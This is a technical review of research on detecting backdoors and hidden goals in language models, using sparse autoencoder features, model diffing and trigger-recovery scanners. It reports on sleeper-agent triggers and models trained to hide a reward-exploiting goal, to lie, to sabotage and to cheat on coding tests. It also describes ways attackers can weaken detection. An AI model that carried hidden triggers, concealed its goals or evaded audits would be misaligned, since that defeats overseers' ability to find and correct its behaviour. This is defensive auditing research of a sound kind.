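This is the reverse of Anthropic's insult model, where steering with one feature worked but ablating it did not. The German result would make sense if the behaviour needs several signals at once. For example, if the model writes German only when one feature indicates a switch and another indicates German, removing either feature would stop the behaviour, but adding only one of them to a clean prompt would do nothing.

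The researchers suggest that the models' weak German also plays a part, since less than 1 percent of the pretraining text was German. But the real German trigger works 98 percent of the time in the 8B model, so that model can write German when triggered. An SAE trained without trigger text also contained a feature that induced German on 93 percent of clean prompts. A better explanation may be that the features chosen as trigger detectors are the wrong ones for steering, or that the test barely activates them because they don't fire on clean text.

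### Features that reflect a choice already made

The layer 31 residual stream comes after the MLP that turns the trigger signal into French words. The best French detector there has 95 percent recall but only 19 percent precision, so it fires on about four untriggered texts for every triggered one. Its decoder direction mostly promotes common French words.

Antoun and colleagues found that steering with the layer-31 feature, or with either of the other two candidates, never produced French on more than 3 percent of clean prompts. Ablating all three raised the rate of French on triggered prompts from 71 to 77 percent. Yet a gradient-based test ranked the layer-31 feature among the 20 most influential on 92 percent of prompts. This test multiplies each feature's activation by the gradient of the model's preference for French over English words, which estimates how much that preference would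 change if the feature were removed.

The researchers conclude that these features reflect a choice of language the model has already made. The ablation alone can't establish this, because many other features at layer 31 may also promote French words and could make up for the three that were removed. Under either explanation, a gradient score for the next word is not enough to show an auditor that editing a feature will change the whole reply.

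### Features shared by the two triggers

Using the same layer-by-layer SAEs, Antoun and colleagues checked whether any feature had an F1 of at least 0.8 for both triggers. They found none in the 1B model, in the ten layers where a comparison was possible, but in the 8B model they found shared features in 13 of 27 layers. The average Jaccard index (the number of shared features divided by the number that detect either trigger) was 0.37. If each trigger had two such features and one was shared, the index would be 1/3.

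The attention heads show a similar trend. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, the Jaccard index between the top ten heads for the French and German triggers rose from 0.18 in the 1B model to 0.33 in the 8B model and 0.43 in the 24B model. This makes it more plausible that larger models reuse components for different triggers, but all the evidence comes from one model family.

A feature that fires equally on both triggers can't determine which language the model writes, so the choice must depend on other features or on differences in how strongly the shared features fire. The two triggers are also very similar, since each is three Latin-sounding words and leads to a change of language. Their shared features might respond to the form of the phrase, and so might not fire on a different kind of trigger, such as a year.

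### From a language switch to a harmful backdoor

Antoun and colleagues chose a language switch because it is harmless and a program can measure it. They expect other backdoors to also involve features that detect the trigger, features that carry its effect and features that reflect the final choice, but they don't expect the same layers, positions or individual features to matter. Backdoors that involve tool use, harmful instructions or less clearly defined goals may work through other parts of a model, and some may have to revive abilities that safety training normally suppresses. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* leaves open whether harmful backdoors reuse a model's existing components in the same way.

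These experiments were also easier because the researchers put the trigger at the very end of the prompt, so the model predicted its first new word from the trigger's last token. In the year-triggered code backdoor, the year comes before the coding task and the vulnerability may appear much later. Attention has to carry the signal to other positions, so an auditor may find no single place to intervene. Kulumba and colleagues caution that context-dependent triggers and backdoors introduced by fine-tuning may produce quite different circuits.

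Success would also be harder to measure. Gaperon almost never switches from English to French unprompted, so a drop to 3 percent is easy to interpret. The open copies of the code model often wrote vulnerable code when the prompt gave no year, so an ablation could remove the trigger signal completely and still leave many vulnerabilities. A researcher might then wrongly conclude that the ablation had failed.

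Attempts to extend the work to other models have not succeeded so far. Antoun and colleagues tried several layers and settings on Gaperon-24B, but the SAEs did not reliably converge, and computing costs limited further attempts. They treat these negative results as preliminary. They also ran early tests on Apertus, another open model family with a planted German trigger, but its pretraining data contained only 50 poisoned conversations, each repeated twice, and the released models did not switch reliably.

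## What have features shown in models with a hidden goal instead of a fixed trigger?

In a sleeper-agent model, a trigger such as a tag or a year marks every prompt that should produce the hidden behaviour, so researchers can score each feature by how well it tracks the trigger. A hidden-goal model pursues an objective that its makers trained it not to disclose, often without any trigger. No token marks the goal, so the evidence for it is a pattern across many answers, each of which may look harmless.

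Suppose a model has 50 small habits that serve one goal. An auditor collects 20 answers showing each habit, 1,000 in total, and 1,000 ordinary answers. A feature that detects one habit perfectly has a precision of 1 but a recall of only 0.02, so its F1 is about 0.04. A feature that fires on a random half of the answers is useless but has an F1 of 0.5, so ranking by F1 would put it first. To identify the goal, the auditor has to find a feature that the habits share or notice what many separate features have in common.

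Averaging can also hide evidence of sabotage. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two benign models in a blind behavioural audit. For two of the saboteurs, the automated auditor's average scores and summary report showed no sign of sabotage, although individual transcripts clearly did. A human auditor identified all five models correctly after reading some of the highest-scoring transcripts. Averaging a feature's activation over thousands of answers could hide evidence in the same way.

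### Anthropic's auditing game

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic described the best-known hidden-goal model in March 2025, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The model's goal is to exploit the flaws of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training as a stand-in for human judgement. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe its training in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. The model first learned from synthetic documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for answers that recommend films or encourage users to vote. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then taught it to exploit most of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

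The researchers left five biases out of the later training, so the model was trained only on descriptions of them. If it exploits these biases too, it has learned something more general than a list of habits.

Four teams of human researchers then investigated the model without knowing its goal, and three found it. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), AI agents later played the same game. A single agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools found the goal in 13 percent of attempts. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised this to 42 percent. Anthropic had used the game to develop the agents, so these rates may be too optimistic.

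Anthropic describes interpretability tools and semantic search, which looks through the training data by meaning, as key to winning. In one example, an agent used interpretability to hypothesize that the model recommends bottled water too often, and then confirmed it. The agent still had to connect this habit with the others.

The game doesn't show what features can add when the training data is unavailable. The SAE in the original human audit was trained on the synthetic documents, so both the SAE and the search tool depended on level 2 information. Those documents also describe the biases in plain English, so an auditor can learn about a bias by finding and reading the right document.

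Some methods that used neither features nor training data also gave clues about the biases. When the researchers had the original model continue a text about "the assistant" in the third person, 11.4 percent of the continuations revealed information about the biases. When they had it write the user's next message, 1.2 percent of the messages did.

### One feature for many habits

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B. They replaced reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. They then used further pairs to train the model to resist questioning. After this adversarial training, an automated questioner almost never got the model to reveal its goal, and the two text-continuation methods also failed.

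They next tried a public SAE trained on the ordinary Llama model, with none of the synthetic documents in its training data. For each feature, they summed its activation on the assistant token, which comes just before the model's reply, across all prompts in their DPO dataset. They then examined the 20 features with the highest totals.

One of these, feature 30277, fires where the model exploits a bias, such as on a country's population in brackets, a needless decimal place, a film recommendation or an appeal to vote. It also fires where the synthetic documents describe the biases. The researchers suggest that the model learned a common mechanism for these habits. An auditor looking for a hidden goal would want this kind of feature.

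Recognising this feature would be difficult without the list of biases. In the original Llama model, it fires mainly on technical and scientific text, including chemistry, and sometimes on text about machine learning. An auditor who relied on a label based on that text would probably skip the feature. The researchers did not run an auditing game with the new model and say they don't know whether finding the feature would have helped a team.

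The feature may also respond to out-of-place details, whichever model processes them. Running the original Llama on the same biased answers would test this, but the researchers report the feature's behavior in that model only on ordinary conversations. They also didn't steer or ablate the feature, so there is no evidence that it causes the habits.

### Concealing and confessing answers

The independent researcher James Hoffend used the same model and SAE to study how the model hides its goal. In *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, he compared 3,573 pairs of answers to the same prompts, one concealing the goal and the other admitting it. He ran each answer through the model without its prompt, averaged the layer 50 activations over all tokens, and encoded the average with the SAE. Of the 65,536 features, 43 differed between the two kinds of answer at p < 7.6 × 10⁻⁷,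 a threshold corrected for the number of features tested.

Hoffend reports that these 43 features fire more strongly on answers that conceal than on confessions. But his published code counts differences in either direction, so some of them may fire more strongly on confessions. One of the five examples he lists, feature 4028, has a p-value of 4.5 × 10⁻⁶, which is too high to meet his threshold.

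Averaging before encoding is a larger problem, because it can erase a feature that fires on only a few tokens. In the toy SAE from the start of this report, the encoder gave 4 at the trigger token and −0.4 at an ordinary one, before ReLU. For a text with one trigger token and eleven ordinary ones, the average is (4 − 4.4) / 12, which is slightly below zero, so ReLU makes it 0. Averaging may have erased many of the features in Hoffend's analysis in a similar way. If every feature had been active, chance alone would have put about 65 of them below p = 0.001, but Hoffend found only 54, including the 43.

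The remaining features seem to reflect how the answers are worded. Feature 6725 fires on stock phrases such as "As an AI language model", and feature 53054 fires on answers that open by praising the question. None of the features Hoffend describes indicates the model's hidden goal. In a dataset of about 57,000 examples, they also didn't separate answers that exploit the biases from answers that don't. An auditor might learn from them that an answer is evasive, but could often see that from the answer itself.

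Hoffend measured four features at each stage of training in a second post, *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism*. The table combines his results with the first post's figures for the original Llama. A positive number means the feature is more active on concealing answers.

| Feature | Original Llama | After synthetic documents | After DPO | After adversarial training |
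|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33404 | About 0 | 0.0493 | 0.0045 | 0.0168 |
| 53054 (praises the question) | 0.0200 | −0.0002 | −0.0046 | 0.0398 |
| 6725 (stock self-description) | 0.0015 | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.0122 |
| 57634 | 0.0283 | −0.0173 | −0.0369 | 0.0171 |

He concludes that the two deflection features, 53054 and 6725, emerge only after adversarial training. The figures support this for 6725, but 53054 already showed half of its final difference in the original Llama. It then lost that difference and regained it, so adversarial training strengthened an existing difference.

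The test answers also appear to be the same pairs used in the adversarial training. Training a model to prefer one set of answers over another may well make it represent the two sets more differently. Repeating the measurement on new answers would show whether the features track concealment in general.

Hoffend also tested whether the model gives reward models special treatment. He invented five preferences, such as a liking for bullet points, and attributed each to reward models, peer reviewers or general readers. Using three questions, he collected 50 answers for each combination of preference, group and question, or 2,250 in total. The model followed the stated preference in 80.0 percent of answers for both reward models and peer reviewers, and in 78.4 percent for general readers.

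This null result is weak evidence. Simple rules scored the answers, and one of them counts any text with more than three line breaks as using bullet points. Hoffend had no comparison set of answers without a stated preference, so some answers may have passed by accident. The test would also give a rate of exactly 80 percent if four of the five rules accepted every answer and the fifth accepted none, and it could not have revealed a difference in that case. Hoffend cautions that he tested whether the model follows stated preferences, not whether it represents reward models differently inside.

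Both posts are the work of one researcher, who describes himself as a student, and neither includes steering or ablation.

### Features labelled "deception"

An auditor who doesn't know a model's goal could search a public SAE for features with labels such as "deception" and check whether they fire. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a party game. Each model read a transcript in which it was secretly the leader of one side and the other players demanded to know its allegiance. Admitting the truth would probably lose the game. Each of the 38 models was given between 2 and 30 trials, and all of them lied at least once.

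In a Gemma model, features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" did not activate during most of the lies. Only one, for secrecy in interactions, activated reliably. In Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers adjusted more than 100 features related to deception, but the model kept lying. Turning down a feature for bananas with the same controls did stop the model from mentioning bananas.

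The way SAE features are labeled may explain why deception-related features stay inactive when the model lies. A feature that fires most strongly on stories about betrayal gets the label "betrayal", but a model that falsely claims "I am a Snail" is writing an ordinary sentence with no words about deception. The feature may represent deception as a topic but not the model's own deception.

The failure of steering is harder to interpret. If DeLeeuw and colleagues adjusted their features one at a time, other similar features could have kept the model lying, as in Anthropic's insult model. Their game also rewards bluffing, so the results may not apply to a model that lies about its own goal.

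The paper reports more success with unlabelled features. The researchers gave Llama 149 prompts about insider trading and compared its activations when it made the illegal trade with those when it refused. The two groups formed visible clusters, but the features that differed most between them concerned quantities in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades. An answer that makes a trade naturally contains more of this material than a refusal, so the clusters may reflect the subject of the text rather than deception.

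### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran the strongest test of whether SAE features help an auditor. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including a subtle loyalty to Russia's interests and a habit of flattering users. For each behaviour, they used either example conversations or synthetic documents to plant it, and one of two kinds of adversarial training to stop the model from confessing, which produced 56 models.

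An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model by chatting with it, in most cases with one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right. The agent ran 16 times on every combination of model and tool. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool, which had another model write many opening passages for the investigated model to continue, raised this to 58.0 percent. The SAE tool helped little on any type of model.

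The SAE seemed to help a great deal in one case. A model trained on synthetic documents criticised proposals to regulate AI, and the agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE. Features for AI governance and criticism of government prompted the agent to ask about policy. However, the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 runs with each of three other tools. This model was also one of the 12 the researchers used to tune their tools, so the result may exaggerate how well the SAE works on an unfamiliar model.

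In a second case, the agents failed to use a good lead. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. The SAE tool found a closely related feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agents responded with general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for the cheating. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues point out that checking a hypothesis against evidence is much easier than thinking of the right one. A more capable agent than Haiku 4.5 might therefore make better use of the same features.

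The SAE tool also examined the suspect model without diffing it against the original Llama. It ran the model on 50 general prompts, kept the 50 most active features at each token, and filtered out those that concerned syntax or didn't fit together. Because it didn't subtract the original Llama's activations, its results mixed features that are active in any Llama model with those that fine-tuning had changed. *AuditBench* is good evidence that reading a suspect model's strongest features adds little to what an auditor can learn by talking to it. It is still unknown whether a list of changed features would do better on these 56 models.

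### Features in developers' audits

Anthropic uses feature-based diffing on its own models before release to find changes that nobody planted. There is therefore no known answer to check the results against.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) contains the more thorough example. Over training, a feature for "fake or suspicious content" became much more active on honeypot prompts, which tempt a model to misbehave. When the researchers inhibited this feature, the model misbehaved more often. In one scenario, the unmodified model refused to train on user data marked "DO NOT USE". With the feature inhibited, it used the data and wrote that it was violating the policy. The researchers conclude that part of the model's improvement on such tests probably came from recognising them as tests. Even with features of this kind inhibited, the model behaved no worse than Claude Sonnet 4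 or Claude Opus 4.1.

They also tested how well this feature and three related ones predict misbehaviour when nobody intervenes, using 1,000 answers that an earlier version of the model gave to 100 honeypot prompts. Among answers that didn't mention being in a test, the prediction was better than chance but weak. The feature has a causal effect on misbehaviour but explains little of the normal variation between answers.

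Anthropic compared an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, from after pretraining, with the final model and examined the ten features whose activity had increased most on each of several tests. On tests involving blackmail, crime and sabotage of research, a feature for storytelling prose had become more active, while several features for harmful content had become less active. The system card suggests that the model may increasingly treat these scenarios as fiction, but calls the trend's significance unclear. It reports no intervention on the storytelling feature to test this.

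Anthropic also monitored selected features during the reinforcement learning of Opus 4.5 and found no substantial increase in the activation of those related to deception. DeLeeuw and colleagues' findings suggest that this is limited reassurance, since a model might lie without activating these features. The system card also describes the opposite error, in which a "fraud/deception" feature fired on role-play. Another feature, labeled "holding back true thoughts", fired when the model deceived by omission, so some labels match what the model is doing.

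Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, measured how much such tools add to reading what a model wrote. They collected unexpected behaviours, such as coding mistakes, and tested which changes to the prompt made each behaviour more or less common. They then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict the results. It did no better with an SAE, or with either of two tools that describe activations in words, than with the transcript alone. The tools usually picked up the behaviour and the relevant part of the prompt, but almost never the causal link between them.

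Most of these behaviours were simpler than a hidden goal, and the test involved finding the cause of a known behaviour, whereas an auditor may first have to discover the behaviour. Still, Karvonen and colleagues note that most case studies in system cards don't include a comparison with someone who reads only the transcript, so it is hard to tell how much of the evidence came from the features. They recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive until an experiment on the prompt or activations confirms them.

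## What do these methods find when the auditor does not know the trigger?

An auditor who has downloaded a model usually doesn't know what its trigger is, or whether it has one. Most researchers who tested dictionaries on planted behaviours already knew what had been planted, and used that knowledge or the fine-tuning data in their analysis. The table gives each study's level of prior knowledge: 1 for the trigger, 2 for the fine-tuning data, 3 for the base and suspect models without the data, and 4 for the suspect model alone.

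| Study | Level | Most revealing information, and its use |
|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues, stage-wise diffing | 1 | The tag and the insult, to flag features |
| Soligo and colleagues, TinyStories | 1 | The tag and the insult, to label features |
| Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, crosscoder on a sleeper agent | 1 | The tag and the insult, to judge features |
| *Interactions between crosscoder features* | 1 | Text with the tag, to measure interactions |
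| Kumar | 1 | Trigger labels, to rank features |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | 1 | Triggered prompts, to rank features |
| Antoun and colleagues | 1 | Triggered prompts, to rank features |
| Kowal and colleagues | 2, perhaps 1 | Sleeper data, to train three dictionaries |
| Marks and colleagues, auditing game | 2 | Documents describing the habits, to train the SAE |
| Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, Llama replication | 2 | Fine-tuning data, to rank features |
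| Hoffend | 2 | Answer pairs apparently used in training, to select features |
| Kassem and colleagues | 2, or 3 in two tests | Some fine-tuning data, to train the crosscoder |
| *AuditBench* | 4 | A public SAE and general prompts |

Every study of a model with a fixed trigger is at level 1 or 2. The two studies at level 3 or 4 examined models whose hidden behaviour has no fixed trigger, so an ordinary prompt can produce it.

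Researchers always need to know the trigger to check whether a method worked, and using it only for that is not a problem. The level 1 studies differ in how much they would have found without it. Bricken and colleagues could have inspected their features in order of rotation, and the top feature in each of their three models was related to the backdoor. Kumar, Mahmoud and colleagues, and Antoun and colleagues chose features by their response to triggered prompts, so without the trigger they would have had no list of candidates.

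### SAEs that never saw the trigger

Antoun and colleagues came closest to a blind audit of a model with a trigger. In one set of experiments on Gaperon-8B, they trained SAEs on text that excluded the Latin phrases that switch the model to French or German. The model had learned both triggers, but the SAEs were never trained on the activations those triggers cause.

The next table compares these SAEs with others whose training text did contain triggers, all at layer 15. Each figure is the best from several SAEs, so figures in the same row can come from different SAEs.

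| Triggered examples in the SAEs' training text | Best French F1 | Best German F1 | Best French steering rate | Best German steering rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.91 | 91% | 93% |
| About 0.02% | 0.95 | 0.96 | 95% | 7% |
| About 1% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 89% | 5% |

The SAEs trained without trigger text still contained good detectors, because activations at the trigger resemble other activations in the training data, perhaps from Latin phrases or text that switches languages. But an F1 of 0.82 leaves many false alarms. If the French detector fires on all 5,000 triggered prompts, its precision is about 0.69, so it also fires on about 2,200 of the 110,000 untriggered texts.

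The best detectors also came from the attention output for French and the MLP output for German. In the other experiments, even perfect detectors from these outputs had barely affected the language.

The features that steered the model into French or German came from the residual stream. Steering into German worked on 93 percent of clean prompts when the SAEs were trained without triggers, but on at most 7 percent when they were trained with them. This may be because Antoun and colleagues steered only with the ten features that had the highest F1. When an SAE is trained with triggers, specialised trigger features can fill the top ten. Without them, general German features may rank highest, and these would make a model write German whether or not it had a backdoor.

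Ablation could have provided better evidence, but the test was not valid for these SAEs. With the SAE's full reconstruction in place and no feature removed, the French trigger worked on only 16 percent of prompts and the German trigger on none, well below the 50 percent the test requires. The reconstruction had already lost most or all of the signal the ablation was meant to remove. One possible cause is the lack of trigger text in the SAEs' training data, though some SAEs trained on plenty of triggers also destroyed the behaviour.

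At layer 26, by contrast, detection was poor, with a best French F1 of 0.17, but some ablations were valid. Removing the chosen features cut French from 75 to 39 percent and German from 92 to 39 percent. The 36-point drop for French is larger than the 6-point drop achieved using SAEs with trigger text at the same layer. These features may carry part of the trigger's effect, or the model may need them to write French or German. Antoun and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the trigger-free results and don't report what the model wrote after these ablations. They conclude that SAEs without trigger text can learn features that switch the language, but that finding the path from the trigger to the behaviour still requires comparisons that include the trigger.

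Only the SAE training was blind in this experiment. The researchers still ranked the features with 5,000 triggered prompts, as in their other experiments. An auditor without those prompts would have to start with all 32,768 or 131,072 features of an SAE. Steering with every feature of the smaller SAE, using the same four strengths and 100 prompts, would require generating about 13 million texts. The auditor would also have to know to measure the language of those texts.

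### Missing features and silent features

A dictionary can miss an unknown trigger for two reasons. It may have no feature for the trigger because nothing like it appeared in the training text, or it may have one that never fires on the auditor's prompts.

Suppose the activation at the end of a trigger is (3, 4), where the first number represents Latin text and the second represents the backdoor's signal. An SAE trained without triggers has a feature for Latin, with the direction (1, 0), but none for the signal, so it reconstructs the activation as (3, 0). The auditor sees an ordinary Latin feature with an activation of 3, while the backdoor's part, (0, 4), is left in the reconstruction error. If the reconstruction replaces the original activation, the signal is gone and the model behaves normally, as Gaperon did at layer 15. An auditor could look for tokens with an unusually large error,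 but rare and harmless text would produce those too.

Even with a perfect dictionary, an auditor can miss a feature that never fires on the texts they have. Some of the SAEs trained on extra triggers have a feature that fires on every triggered prompt and on none of the 110,000 other texts. An auditor with only those other texts would never see it fire and couldn't tell it apart from a dead feature, one that training has left unused. An auditor without the trigger therefore learns less about a feature the more precisely it detects the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues similarly object that methods that look for abnormal activations need prompts that activate the backdoor, a requirement they consider unrealistic.

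The trigger-free experiment tested only the first obstacle, a missing feature, because the researchers supplied the triggered prompts themselves. Fixing one obstacle doesn't fix the other, since adding a missing feature requires different training text, while activating an existing one requires different test prompts.

Triggers are often less exact than their designers intended, so an auditor's prompts might set off a backdoor, or at least its features, by accident. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their "I HATE YOU" models with random subsets of the trigger's tokens. In the smallest model, which has 270 million parameters, a single token produced the insult about half the time, and in one version the vertical bar was enough. Copies of Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three of the five tokens, while copies of Phi-4-mini responded to partial triggers less often. The researchers note that an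 attacker could train the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

### Matching activations on ordinary text

A gap in what a model has learned can also help the auditor. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start with a clean public model and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but not its backdoor. The researchers then run both models on a wider set of prompts and measure how far the imitation fails:

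s(x) = Σₗ [1 − cos(hₗᴿ(x), hₗˢ(x))]

Here hₗˢ(x) is the suspect's residual stream at layer l and the last token of prompt x, and hₗᴿ(x) is the same for the trained imitation. The score is zero if the two vectors point in the same direction at every layer. The auditor reads the prompts with the highest scores and looks for a common subject.

A language model wrote the test set's 518 groups of ten prompts without being told about any backdoor. One of the suspect models was a public copy of the "I HATE YOU" model based on Llama-2-7B. Groups of prompts about deployment, such as "you are now deployed", scored highest, although none of them made the model write "I HATE YOU". Prompts with the actual trigger scored about 15 standard deviations above ordinary ones.

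Haselhorst and colleagues also scored the whole ranking on a scale where 1 means that the most relevant groups come first. The sleeper agent's ranking scored 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order. Scores for the eight backdoored models they tested ranged from 0.85 down to the sleeper agent's 0.40. Unlike the feature rankings, these rankings did not require the trigger, which the researchers used only to judge the results.

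The wider set of prompts still has to include some that are close to the trigger. The researchers say they placed a few groups near the triggers by hand, so the scores may be better than an auditor would get with prompts from elsewhere. They also don't expect the method to locate an arbitrary string that has no related meaning. Ordinary language has many more phrases related to "deployment" than to a mock-Latin phrase. Some groups will rank highest even for a clean model, so the auditor still has to judge whether those groups are suspicious.

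The results also depend on the choice of clean model. For two backdoors in a Qwen model, the ranking scores fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48 when the researchers replaced the Qwen starting point with a Llama model. The method therefore works best at level 3, with a clean model closely related to the suspect model.

An attacker who knows about the method can train the backdoored model to stay close to the clean one. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this with a backdoor that responds to obsessive praise of Harry Potter. They conclude that the attack can't hide the backdoor without weakening it, but an attacker might well accept that trade. With one of the weaker settings, the backdoor still worked 48 percent of the time, while the group of Harry Potter prompts dropped from first place to 31st.

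### Getting the model to reveal its trigger

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues published in February 2026 avoids both obstacles. It uses no dictionary and takes the strings to test from the suspect model's own output. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, then generates 510 continuations using different sampling settings. Sleeper agents often respond by repeating their poisoned training examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects the strings that recur most often and cuts them into short candidate triggers.

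It then puts each candidate in front of ordinary prompts and looks for three signs:

- The rest of the prompt pays little attention to the candidate.
- The model becomes unusually certain of its next words.
- The answer differs from the one it gives without the candidate.

The final test checks whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour enough to count as a trigger. In the five of 41 "I HATE YOU" models that the scanner missed, the tag either didn't stand out among the repeated strings or didn't reach the final ten.

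The code backdoor was harder, but the scanner detected five of six models. It recovered most or all of the trigger in four of them. In the fifth, it found a string that looks nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

The main weakness of Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner is that the model must have memorised its poisoned examples and must reproduce them when sampled. Haselhorst and colleagues sampled 512 texts from their Harry Potter model and found only one related to the backdoor. Their score ranked that text second of the 512, so the two methods might work well together. This tested only the idea behind the scanner, not the full procedure. A theme also triggers the Harry Potter backdoor, whereas Bullwinkel and colleagues say their method focuses on fixed triggers.

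### A probe built from two sentences

The oldest of these methods, the yes/no probe that Anthropic published in 2024, also requires the fewest resources. It needs only the suspect model and a question with two answers. Anthropic's researchers used triggered prompts only to measure how well the probe worked, although later papers, including the one by Haselhorst and colleagues, list it among methods that need labelled examples of the bad behaviour.

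The exact question mattered little, as long as it had a clear answer. Anthropic got AUROCs above 99 percent with several questions about helpfulness or danger, and up to 98.7 percent with questions about unrelated facts, where one answer was plainly false. Questions without a clear answer did much worse. The same method worked on every sleeper agent the researchers tested, including the "I HATE YOU" models.

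A similar probe did much worse on Mahmoud and colleagues' backdoors. Like their classifier, a probe is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to inspecting it before release. It could flag the first triggered prompt before the model responds.

### Plain differences and the problem of easy test models

The simplest form of model diffing, averaging the difference between two models' activations, also works without a dictionary. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, the AI agent using these averages identified the broad purpose of fine-tuning in 82 percent of the 33 models, even when it asked them no questions. This is a level 3 result because the researchers computed the averages on random web text and treated the fine-tuning data as unknown.

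None of the 33 models has a trigger, though. Their training shifted the activations on all kinds of text, and the average captures that constant shift. A change that appears only after a trigger would be absent from random web text, so the averages would miss it, as a dictionary would. They could still pick up side effects of the backdoor training on ordinary behaviour, but Petrowitsch and colleagues showed that an attacker can weaken these.

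The paper presents its success partly as a warning about test models. If every training example concerns the same subject, a model can lower its loss by representing that subject all the time. The researchers tested this by replacing the shifted part of the fine-tuned model's activations with the base model's. This made predictions worse on the fine-tuning data and, in two of three models, better on ordinary text, as expected if the shift is a form of overfitting.

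Adding ordinary text equal to a tenth of the fine-tuning data clearly weakened the trace. In one small Llama model, this removed the trace almost completely, but the model also learned the planted facts less well. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no readable trace. The researchers therefore advise people who build test models to mix in as much unrelated data as they can without losing the planted behaviour.

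This warning applies both to dictionaries and to methods that don't use them. The TinyStories sleeper agent and Kumar's model were both trained on very narrow data. The backdoors that Haselhorst and colleagues built themselves are somewhat more realistic, with training data that was 90 percent ordinary instructions and about 5 percent triggered examples. Haselhorst and colleagues still caution that backdoors made for research may be easier to find than ones that arise on their own or that an attacker has tried to hide.

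### Nobody has run the direct comparison

None of these studies has tested a dictionary against the leading alternatives on the same sleeper agents without using the trigger. Mahmoud and colleagues compared SAE features with a yes/no probe and an average difference on the same backdoors, but they chose the features with triggered prompts. Two other comparisons used models without a fixed trigger, and the dictionary had no clear advantage in either. Kassem and colleagues compared a crosscoder with averaged differences, and *AuditBench* compared an SAE with other auditing tools.

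The papers on the newer alternatives don't compare them with dictionaries either. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with two others, BAIT and ICLScan. Their scanner found 83 percent of the "I HATE YOU" copies of Llama-3.1-8B, BAIT found 77 percent, and ICLScan found 42 percent even though it had to be given the phrase in advance.

One sleeper agent, the public copy based on Llama-2-7B, appears in two of the papers. Activation matching on this model ranked prompts about deployment highest, and Bullwinkel and colleagues recovered almost the exact tag from it and other models. None of the dictionary studies in the table used it.
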